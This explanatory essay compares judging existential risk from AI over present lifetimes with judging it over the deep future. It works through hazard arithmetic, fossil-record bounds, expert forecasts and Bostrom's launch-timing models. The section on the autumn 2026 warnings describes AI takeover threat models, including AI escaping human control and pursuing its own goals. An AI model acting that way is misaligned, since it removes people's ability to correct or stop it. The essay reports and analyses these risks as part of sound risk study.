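# Judging existential risk by the lifetimes of today's tech leaders or by the deep future

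## The two time scales and the terms used to compare them

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or suffers a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. How large that risk looks, and what anyone should do about it, depends partly on the time scale used to judge it. Some people judge it over the expected lifetimes of people now alive, while others judge it over thousands of years and count the people who might be born in that time. The two approaches can lead to opposite advice about the same technology, and they now conflict most directly over artificial intelligence.

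At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that many people there mean about two years when they speak of the long term. "When I say long-term, I mean like 200 years," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). He compared the present to 1834 or 1835, a few years after the first commercial railway opened between Manchester and Liverpool, when a sceptic could have complained that steam engines had changed nothing. He argued that even if all progress in AI stopped today, nobody could yet know the consequences of the systems already in use. Engineers can test a steam engine for accidents, but they cannot test its effects on geopolitics in a laboratory. Meanwhile, he said, a lot of smart and powerful people worry about what investors will say in the next quarterly report.

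The two-year figure is Harari's impression of the conversations around him, not a measurement. His 200 years is short by the standards of philosophers who write about the deep future, but longer than anyone in the room could expect to live.

### The two positions

Harari's remark fits a wider complaint that people misjudge humanity's prospects when they think only as far ahead as a human lifetime, and above all the lifetimes of the people who run AI companies. A danger that seems tolerable over thirty years may be intolerable over three thousand, and a change that looks harmless after five years may turn out badly after a hundred. If humanity survives for long, most of the people with a stake in its survival have not been born yet, so a decision-maker who considers only the present generation leaves out most of what is at stake.

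The opposing position is that a few powerful people will settle most of the risk in the coming years, so we should focus on the near term. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a well-known case for this focus in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He wrote that AI with goals hostile to human interests might kill "you and everyone you know", not merely remote descendants in the year 30,000. In his view, starting with the question of whether those descendants matter as much as we do adds a controversial premise that an already strong case does not need. Some people plan their own lives around the near-term risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from advanced AI, has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade because he thinks AI will wipe out humanity, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares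 hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

### Four questions in one dispute

Put this way, the two sides seem to disagree about a single thing, namely how far ahead to look. But "how far ahead" can mean several things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them. At least four questions are involved:

- Whose lives count?
- How long a period does a forecast cover?
- When do the decisive choices fall?
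- Who makes those choices?

Whose lives count is a moral question that no discovery about AI will answer. One can care only about people who already exist, or also about everyone who may ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the deep future a subject of study, takes the narrower view for the sake of argument in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He calls this view the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one that includes all possible future generations. He notes that individual deaths stand out from the first perspective, while existential risks become a central concern from the second.

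A statement of risk also needs a period. "A one in ten chance of extinction" has no definite meaning until someone adds "this decade" or "in the next ten thousand years". The choice of period is separate from the choice of whose lives to count. Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now but looks many centuries ahead, because he thinks advanced AI could produce medicine that would keep them alive that long. Someone who cares about people not yet born may want a forecast for only the next ten years, because that is when something can be done.

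Decisive choices can also come long before their effects. Harari, who used a 200-year horizon, gave leaders a ten-year deadline in another talk at the same Davos meeting, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He told them that in ten years it would be too late for them to decide whether AIs should function as persons in financial markets, courts and churches, because somebody else would already have decided. For social media, he said, the time to act had been ten years ago. He was talking about legal and social standing, not extinction, but in general, slow consequences can follow from choices that people must make quickly or not at all.

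Power over these choices might lie with a handful of executives, with governments or with voters, or a competition that no participant controls might drive them. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, leans towards the executives, arguing that tech leaders' beliefs about where the world is heading, their "eschatology", are shaping how AI is developed behind closed doors. That is an opinion piece, and influence over how a technology develops is much weaker than control over humanity's survival. Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. If a few people do decide, their own time horizons matter. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole, because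 they face death anyway and may see AI as the only way to delay it.

Separating these questions shows that some views that sound contradictory are compatible. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay responding to Bostrom's paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's single-minded focus on people alive today and says that he cares about future generations. He also mentions that he is 58 and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than just about anyone over the race towards superintelligence, and hence over whether Häggström lives to 65. Häggström cares about the people of the deep future, but he expects the dangerous moment within a few years and thinks one man's decisions will strongly affect it.

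People can care about the far future without neglecting present dangers, contrary to a common argument. Alexander, who would prefer that they talked less about the far future, observed that the typical pandemic project backed by the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund, two grant-makers whose stated aims include the long term, was meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. Contrary to another common argument, the far future does not become irrelevant when a danger is close, because closeness determines only when to act. How much would be lost, and therefore how much it is worth giving up to avoid the danger, still depends on whose lives are counted.

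### What the terms mean

*Extinction* means that no human beings are left. *Existential risk* is wider, since it also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of what it could have become. Many writers treat the two as synonyms because "existential" sounds so much like "extinction", and Alexander's post comes close to doing so. The difference matters for the choice of time scale. A world regime that kept everyone now alive fed, safe and reasonably content, but that nobody could ever remove or reform, might look acceptable when judged over present lifetimes and still be one of the worst things that ever happened when judged over ten thousand years. The usual term for such an irreversible condition is *lock-in*.

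An existential catastrophe is one after which no correction is possible, so the scale of suffering alone does not make a catastrophe existential. On the Davos panel, Harari described how people tried imperialism, Bolshevism and Nazism as ways of running an industrial society. He counted 200 years of terrible wars and hundreds of millions of casualties before the world thought it had found a benign way. Later generations were still able to learn from that history. With AI, he worried about whether humanity would get a second chance after a wrong bet. *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), the Forum's own live blog, also records his call for a "correction mechanism" in its summary of the session.

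*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of it. People use both terms loosely. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is already close to superintelligence. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely, saying that his argument does not depend on where the line is drawn. The distinction matters somewhat for questions of time scale, because a delay between the two would give people time to study a powerful system before a far more powerful one exists.

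*Longtermism* is the view that looking after future people should be among the main moral priorities of the present. *Strong longtermism* is the view that it should be the top one. The philosopher William MacAskill, who did much to popularise longtermism, drew this distinction in a reply to Alexander's post. He prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks the two currently lead to the same actions most of the time. Neither view implies that the dangers themselves are far off.

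The *lifetime standard* means judging a choice by its effects on people now alive, over the years they can expect to live. The *deep-future standard* means judging it by its effects over thousands of years or more, including effects on people not yet born. Someone can apply the deep-future standard to see what it implies for a decision without being a longtermist. The lifetime standard is not a form of selfishness, because it covers everyone alive, including today's newborns, some of whom will live into the next century. Judging a choice only over the remaining years of one sixty-year-old chief executive is much narrower, and criticisms of one approach don't automatically apply to the other.

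### Why the two positions meet over AI

For many dangers, the choice of time scale changes how much effort on prevention seems worthwhile, but not whether prevention is desirable. Neither people alive today nor their descendants would gain from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. The same is true of a large asteroid impact, but the chance of one within any single lifetime is so small that asteroids seem to be a concern for the deep future.

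AI differs because the same technology that might kill people alive today might also save them. If superintelligence went well, it could cure diseases and perhaps slow or reverse ageing, and people who die before it arrives would miss those benefits. A delay that makes AI safer may therefore do little harm to future generations but a lot of harm to somebody who is old or ill today. In 2022 MacAskill warned that if campaigners stressed the power of AI to people who were not longtermists, some of them would notice how much they personally stood to gain, judge the risk small by comparison, and want to go faster. Bostrom's 2026 paper examines a similar case, although it allows for risks that are far from small. Considering only existing people, he suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström finds the push for speed "abhorrent" in present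 circumstances and complains that Bostrom says nothing about asking the world's population for its consent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the most thorough treatment of the lifetime standard, covers only half of the comparison, and Bostrom did not offer it as a final verdict. In a note at the top of the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal side too, but set it aside to keep the text from growing and might never do it.

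The whole comparison has no obvious founding text, but parts of it appear in moral philosophy, the economics of growth, internet forums and journalism. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, already makes the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive now are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. Bostrom lists predecessors going back to his 2003 essay on what is lost by delaying technology, including several economists' papers on how much danger a society should accept in exchange for growth. He adds that most of this earlier work took the impersonal perspective.

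On the forums, the argument has often been about persuasion. Alexander thought that the threat of imminent death would move people more than an appeal to distant generations. MacAskill answered that, in tests, the educated public had responded about equally well to both ideas, and that a message about AI risk in particular might do worse than either. This argument is about how to talk about the danger and doesn't settle how big it is or over what period to add it up.

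## How extinction risk adds up over a lifetime, a century and a millennium

Extinction becomes nearly certain if even a small yearly risk lasts long enough. By the same arithmetic, a large risk that passes quickly may be followed by a fairly safe future.

### A danger that stays constant

The *annual hazard*, written *r*, is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *r*. To get through two years it must survive the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*), and each further year adds another factor. If the hazard never changes, the probability of surviving *T* years is

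(1 − *r*)^*T*

and the *cumulative risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once in that period, is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. If the hazard varies from year to year, one multiplies the separate yearly survival probabilities instead.

Suppose the annual hazard of extinction is 0.1%. Over 40 years, about the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, the cumulative risk is roughly 4%. Over 1,000 years it is 63%, and over 10,000 years the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. Multiplying the hazard by the number of years works for short periods (0.1% × 40 = 4%) but overstates the risk for long ones, giving 100% after 1,000 years, because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then.

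This is the strongest argument that a lifetime is too short a window. A person with 40 years left might accept a 4% risk, particularly if whatever causes it also brings large benefits. The same hazard gives humanity only an even chance of lasting another 700 years. Seeing the problem requires only the assumption that the hazard persists, not any theory about the moral worth of future people.

That assumption also determines how much a safety measure achieves. If a reform permanently cut the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 37% to 90%. If the reform lapsed after 40 years, the chance would rise only to 38%. Both reforms would protect people equally well for the next 40 years, so people alive today would hardly notice the difference.

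### A danger that passes

Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in the coming decade and the risk then drops to 1 in 100,000 a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.9 × 0.99999^990, or about 89%, so the cumulative risk is about 11%. Roughly nine tenths of that risk falls in the first ten years.

| Period | Risk if the hazard is always 0.1% a year | Risk if it is 10% in the first decade, then 0.001% a year |
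|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 40 years | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 18.6% |

With a dangerous decade, looking only at a lifetime (the next 40 years) would miss very little of the risk over the next thousand years. The table also shows that we cannot tell which kind of danger we face from the risk over a century alone. The two columns almost agree after 100 years, but 900 years later one risk is nearly six times the other.

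A *background risk*, such as the steady 0.1%, continues every year while some condition lasts. A *transition risk* comes once, when humanity goes through a change, and most of the danger in the right-hand column is of this type. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book, calling them "state risk" and "step risk". McAleese (2022) applied it to AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are background risks, because the chance of at least one grows each year. McAleese treated the launch of the first superintelligence as a transition. Total risk would jump at the launch and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes.

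The second half of that argument is a hypothesis about what superintelligence could do, and the long-run risk depends heavily on it. If the 10% risk came back every decade, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.9^100, about 1 in 38,000. In an intermediate case, each danger passes but another replaces it. If every century brought one new technology with a one-off 10% risk, the total risk over ten centuries would be 65%, about the same as under the constant hazard. A transition therefore makes the long run safer only if few others follow it, and whether risk will fall after this century is disputed.

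Delaying superintelligence also lowers one kind of risk while raising the other. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built at once would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. Each year of waiting would add only about 0.0001% from natural disasters. On those numbers, delay reduces total risk unless other human-made dangers add more than about 1% a year. McAleese called the estimates very uncertain, and the 50% was a guess based on the state of safety research four years ago, but the same comparison can be made with other numbers.

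### Not knowing the hazard

So far this section has treated the hazard as a known number. In practice, people are unsure of it by a factor of a hundred or more. Averaging the possible values, which is the natural way to handle this uncertainty, gives a badly wrong answer over long periods.

Suppose the annual hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. At 1%, humanity almost certainly dies out within 1,000 years. At 0.001%, it has a 99% chance of surviving that long. The overall chance of survival is therefore about 50%. Averaging the rates first gives a hazard of about 0.5% a year, and a chance of surviving 1,000 years of under 1%. That is wrong because the actual hazard is one of the two rates, not their average. Over 40 years, the mistake only lowers the estimated chance of survival from 83% to 82%, so people who work with short periods have little reason to notice it.

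Survival is evidence for the lower of the two hazards. Someone who began with even odds between them should put only about 27% on the higher one after humanity survives a century, and less than 1% after 500 years. Their expected hazard falls over time even though the world has become no safer.

Over a long enough period, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on how likely it is that the hazard is very low. A pessimist who is 90% sure that the annual hazard is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that it is 0.001%, should still give humanity about a one in ten chance of lasting 1,000 years. The constant 0.1% hazard in the first example leads to near-certain extinction within 10,000 years partly because the example treats that rate as certain.

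### What the fossil record can tell us

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk of natural extinction can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates that limit using the continuous form of the constant-hazard model, in which the chance of surviving *t* years at an extinction rate *μ* is e^(−*μt*). It takes 200,000 years as a cautious age for *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors would have had about one chance in a million of surviving that long at a natural extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, and about one chance in ten at 1 in 87,000. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. When it counts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, it puts the rate below 1 in 870,000.

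Taken over 1,000 years, these limits come to about 7%, 1% and 0.1%. They are ceilings, so the real risk may be far lower.

One objection is that the evidence is biased, because only a species that has survived can dig up its own fossils, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long it takes a species to become capable of studying its past. In their simplest model, the bias at most roughly doubles the limits, because if extinction rates were very high, the few species lucky enough to reach science would mostly have done so quickly and would have a short history. The bias becomes severe only if a species has almost no chance of developing science before it is nearly 200,000 years old. The researchers found that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000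 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species.

This is the firmest estimate of extinction risk available, but it leaves out most of what people now worry about. It applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Our ancestors had no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so their survival is no evidence about those risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrated this limitation with John F. Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

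The steady 0.1% hazard in the first example is 14 times that limit, so it cannot come from natural causes. Anyone who believes in a hazard that large must attribute it to something people have made, and then explain why a danger with such a recent cause would last for thousands of years.

### Older forecasts for the century

Forecasters have had to rely on judgement to estimate the risks from human-made dangers. The best-known estimates before the current wave of warnings came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the fossil-record paper, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. McAleese reports that Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at about 10% over the 21st century. Ord's figure for all natural causes together was about 1 in 10,000 per century. Both figures are for existential risk, which includes outcomes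 other than extinction.

Ord's 10% estimate already allows for the serious effort he expected humanity to put into making AI safe. McAleese thought the risk would be far higher if nobody tried. Readers who take the 10% as a reason to make less effort undermine the assumption behind it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve on individual judgement by having forecasters argue with one another. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), the organisers recruited 170 people, half specialists in the relevant dangers and half "superforecasters", generalists with a good record in short-term forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone. They then debated within groups of their own type, and later in mixed groups, revising their numbers after each round. Finally, they saw other groups' forecasts and arguments. Most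 participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The two groups still disagreed afterwards. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, while the median specialist gave about 10%. The gap was much wider for extinction, where Clancy calculated the annual risks from new biological dangers that the answers implied and found the specialists' figure to be about 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy regards the tournament as the best source available and leans towards the superforecasters. But the groups stayed this far apart after hearing each other's arguments, so they were probably starting from different assumptions about events that nobody has ever seen, which an average of their answers would hide.

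### The warnings of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, several people close to AI development gave estimates of the risk over much shorter periods. The first was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In a post that Gioino quotes, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some security experts answered that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

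Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote of the possibility that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's "the end of the decade" is about four years away. Spread evenly, his minimum of 10% is about 1% a year, but he probably didn't mean that the risk is the same every year. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger said current risks are low and the larger danger lies in a future without proper safeguards. The statement Stanciuc quotes doesn't mention safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the 10% allows for the chance that somebody puts them in place.

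Paul Christiano's estimates concern a different event. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, mainly because AI might soon automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. That month he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and acknowledged that these were subjective judgements, according to Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*. Under the survival formula, a constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% after three years. To reach 15%, the hazard must rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years, so Christiano expected the danger to grow.

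In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published a few days later, he said that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. That wording could fit either his earlier 4% or a real increase. The coin flip should not replace the 15%, because it assumes development at full speed, while the 15% was his estimate with everything taken into account.

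A takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one, but he also described a takeover that people survive as the end of human self-determination. If permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Extinction is harder to bring about. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of the possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everybody, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, used an even broader category. Dellinger quotes his estimate of "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI will stop people from living normally, whether because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such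 as a major war. His 20%, Christiano's 15% and Hubinger's 10% are therefore not estimates of the same quantity.

Nate Soares gave the highest figure. Asked in October whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", as Gioino reports. Yet he does not think extinction is inevitable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. For someone nearly certain of that, a ten-year estimate is mostly a forecast of whether people will build superintelligence within the decade and whether governments will stop them, so his estimate could be wrong even if the essay's argument is right.

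The same essay shows how details can get lost when people repeat such numbers. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It then quotes him putting "the existential threat" above 50%, without giving a period. Readers can't tell how far the two statements conflict without knowing that period and whether he meant extinction both times.

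### Why no track record can settle it

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10% of the days to which they gave a 10% chance. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and no one would be left to score the forecasts if it did. The tournament's organisers promised prizes for accuracy, but only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and skill at those may not carry over to questions about 2100. The fossil record gives some evidence about past extinctions, but none of them involved superintelligence.

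Survival will be weak evidence about which forecasts were right. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one of whom gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and the other 0.1%. If humanity is still here in ten years, their trust in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the first had forecast 50%, like Soares, it should fall to about 33%. These figures assume that the forecasts are unconditional. If governments halted the development of superintelligence next year, we would learn almost nothing from our survival about what would have happened otherwise.

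Some steps in the argument are easier to test than the conclusion. In the interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. People will know by November 2027 whether it has arrived, but its absence would not refute a one-in-three forecast, and a slowdown would leave the forecast untested.

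## What follows if only the people alive today count

How much extinction risk anyone should accept depends partly on what people hope to gain. People alive today could gain a great deal, because without some medical revolution nearly all of them will be dead within a century. In a February 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom works out how much risk that gain might justify.

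### The surgery analogy

On the person-affecting view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the generations never born would add nothing to the loss. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but still lived a long and happy life, the end of humanity would be no loss on the strictest version of this view.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as several writers have. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, but the small daily risk of a fatal attack accumulates. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book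 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom concludes that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He called this "clear" in the working paper but only "plausible" in the forum version.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is Bostrom's rounding of the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). A failed launch kills everyone immediately. After a successful launch, new medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate, the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

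If the probability of failure is *x*, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That beats 40 years when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, the average is 140 years, more than three times what people have now, even though nine times out of ten everybody dies on the day of the launch.

The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

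*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

*m*₀ is a person's annual hazard of dying before the launch, and *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful one. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. When a hazard is constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so 40 years gives an *m*₀ of 1/40 and 1,400 years gives an *m*₁ of 1/1,400. Never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*) · *q*₁/*m*₁. The rule gives the values of *x* for which launching is worth more. If life is equally good before and after, the weights cancel and the limit is again 97%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

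The highest acceptable risk is much lower if the medicine adds fewer years of life. If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit is 33%, or 67% if all 60 years are also twice as good. Even a one in three chance of killing everyone, in exchange for 20 extra years, is far above the risk that regulators would tolerate in an aircraft or a drug. The limits are this high mainly because the calculation adds up expected years of life and compares the totals.

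### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's second model, safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it improves the chance of a successful launch by more, in proportion, than the share of people who die in the meantime. From the formulas in his appendix, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

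(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *s* is the rate of safety progress, written as a continuous rate (a cut of 10% a year makes *s* about 0.105).

With safety progress of 10% a year, that level is about 19%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, people should wait 9.4 years for the risk to fall that far. If it would carry a 20% risk, they should wait eight months, and if it would carry a 5% risk, they should launch at once. With no safety progress, *s* is zero and the limit is again 97%.

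Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If researchers halve the risk every year, a launch that would be 50% risky today is worth delaying by only 3.9 years, because by then most of the risk is gone. If they remove only 1% of it a year, people should accept the 50% risk immediately, because their chance of dying while they wait rises faster than the launch risk falls. Waits are longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

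The model overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. A constant hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.8% of the world's population. A constant hazard gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, since most people die old. With the actual death rate in the same formula, and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk at which to launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. The best wait in the example above would therefore be considerably longer than 9.4 years, although the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

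### How people value extra years

So far, every year of life has counted the same, regardless of when it comes or how long the person has already lived. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three cumulative steps. The table shows how long it is best to wait if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model includes | Launch today is 20% risky | Launch today is 50% risky | Launch today is 80% risky |
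|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Someone with a *pure time preference* values a benefit less just because it comes later. At 3% a year, the distant centuries that made launching attractive count for almost nothing. An expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years people have now are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. A standard economic discount rate is therefore enough to cut the paper's most striking number by more than half, even without any concern for future generations. Discounting can also make the best wait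 much longer. If launching today is 80% risky and research removes only 0.1% of the risk a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 612 years. For people alive now, this amounts to never launching, since none of them would be there to benefit.

A better life after the launch brings the date forward again, but only up to a point. In the example with a 50% risk, the wait would still be about 3.6 years even if that life were infinitely good, because a person who dies in a failed launch enjoys none of it and a short delay greatly improves the odds. Discounting lengthens the wait when people expect life to get no better, because impatient people want to put off the danger, but it shortens the wait when they expect a much better life and want it soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, adding the 3% discount shortens the wait in this example from 9.2 years to 6.7.

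The last row allows for the possibility that a person may value a tenth extra decade less than the first. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *x* years, already adjusted for quality and discounted, is proportional to *x*^0.74. The exponent is typical of studies in which people traded length of life against health. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the person refuses the coin flip. But they would accept it if heads multiplied those adjusted years by slightly more than 2.5. Many people would surely refuse that too, and for them the model is not cautious enough. Even with this refinement, the best launch date in the 50% example still carries a 21% chance that everyone dies.

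In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who must choose how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner should tolerate far more cumulative risk if AI also lowers mortality. Jones treats the danger as a background risk that lasts as long as the AI runs, while Bostrom treats the launch as a single transition, after which AI poses no further danger.

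Some people hold that a life is complete at around seventy and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence of whether anyone would gamble the years they have for a chance of another thousand.

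### A pause after AGI becomes possible

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then separates the time until AGI is technically ready from any deliberate pause after that and before large-scale deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is ready, when researchers can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In a typical scenario, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

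On those figures, the first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. If AGI were ready today and launching it carried a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 26%. For most other starting points, the best pause is between a few months and a few years. If the developer could also speed up the earlier phase, it would often be better to skip five years of ordinary research, reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

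The reliability of these pauses depends on the assumed timetable. Many of the best waits in his table are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the moments when he assumes safety progress slows down. If the fast phase lasted four years instead of one, the recommended pause could be much longer. If studying the finished system taught researchers little, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. Nobody has yet measured any of these rates for a superintelligent system.

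The best length for a pause also depends on ordinary mortality. If a treatment for ageing arrived without AGI and cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If AI short of AGI made the world more dangerous, by spreading biological weapons or provoking wars, people would have less reason to wait. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality around that time is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials before they reach most of the world.

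His final model adds safety tests. The developer does not know whether the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and begins by treating each as equally likely. Each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A test exposes most of the very dangerous systems but barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% one. The developer launches after enough passes and keeps working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance.

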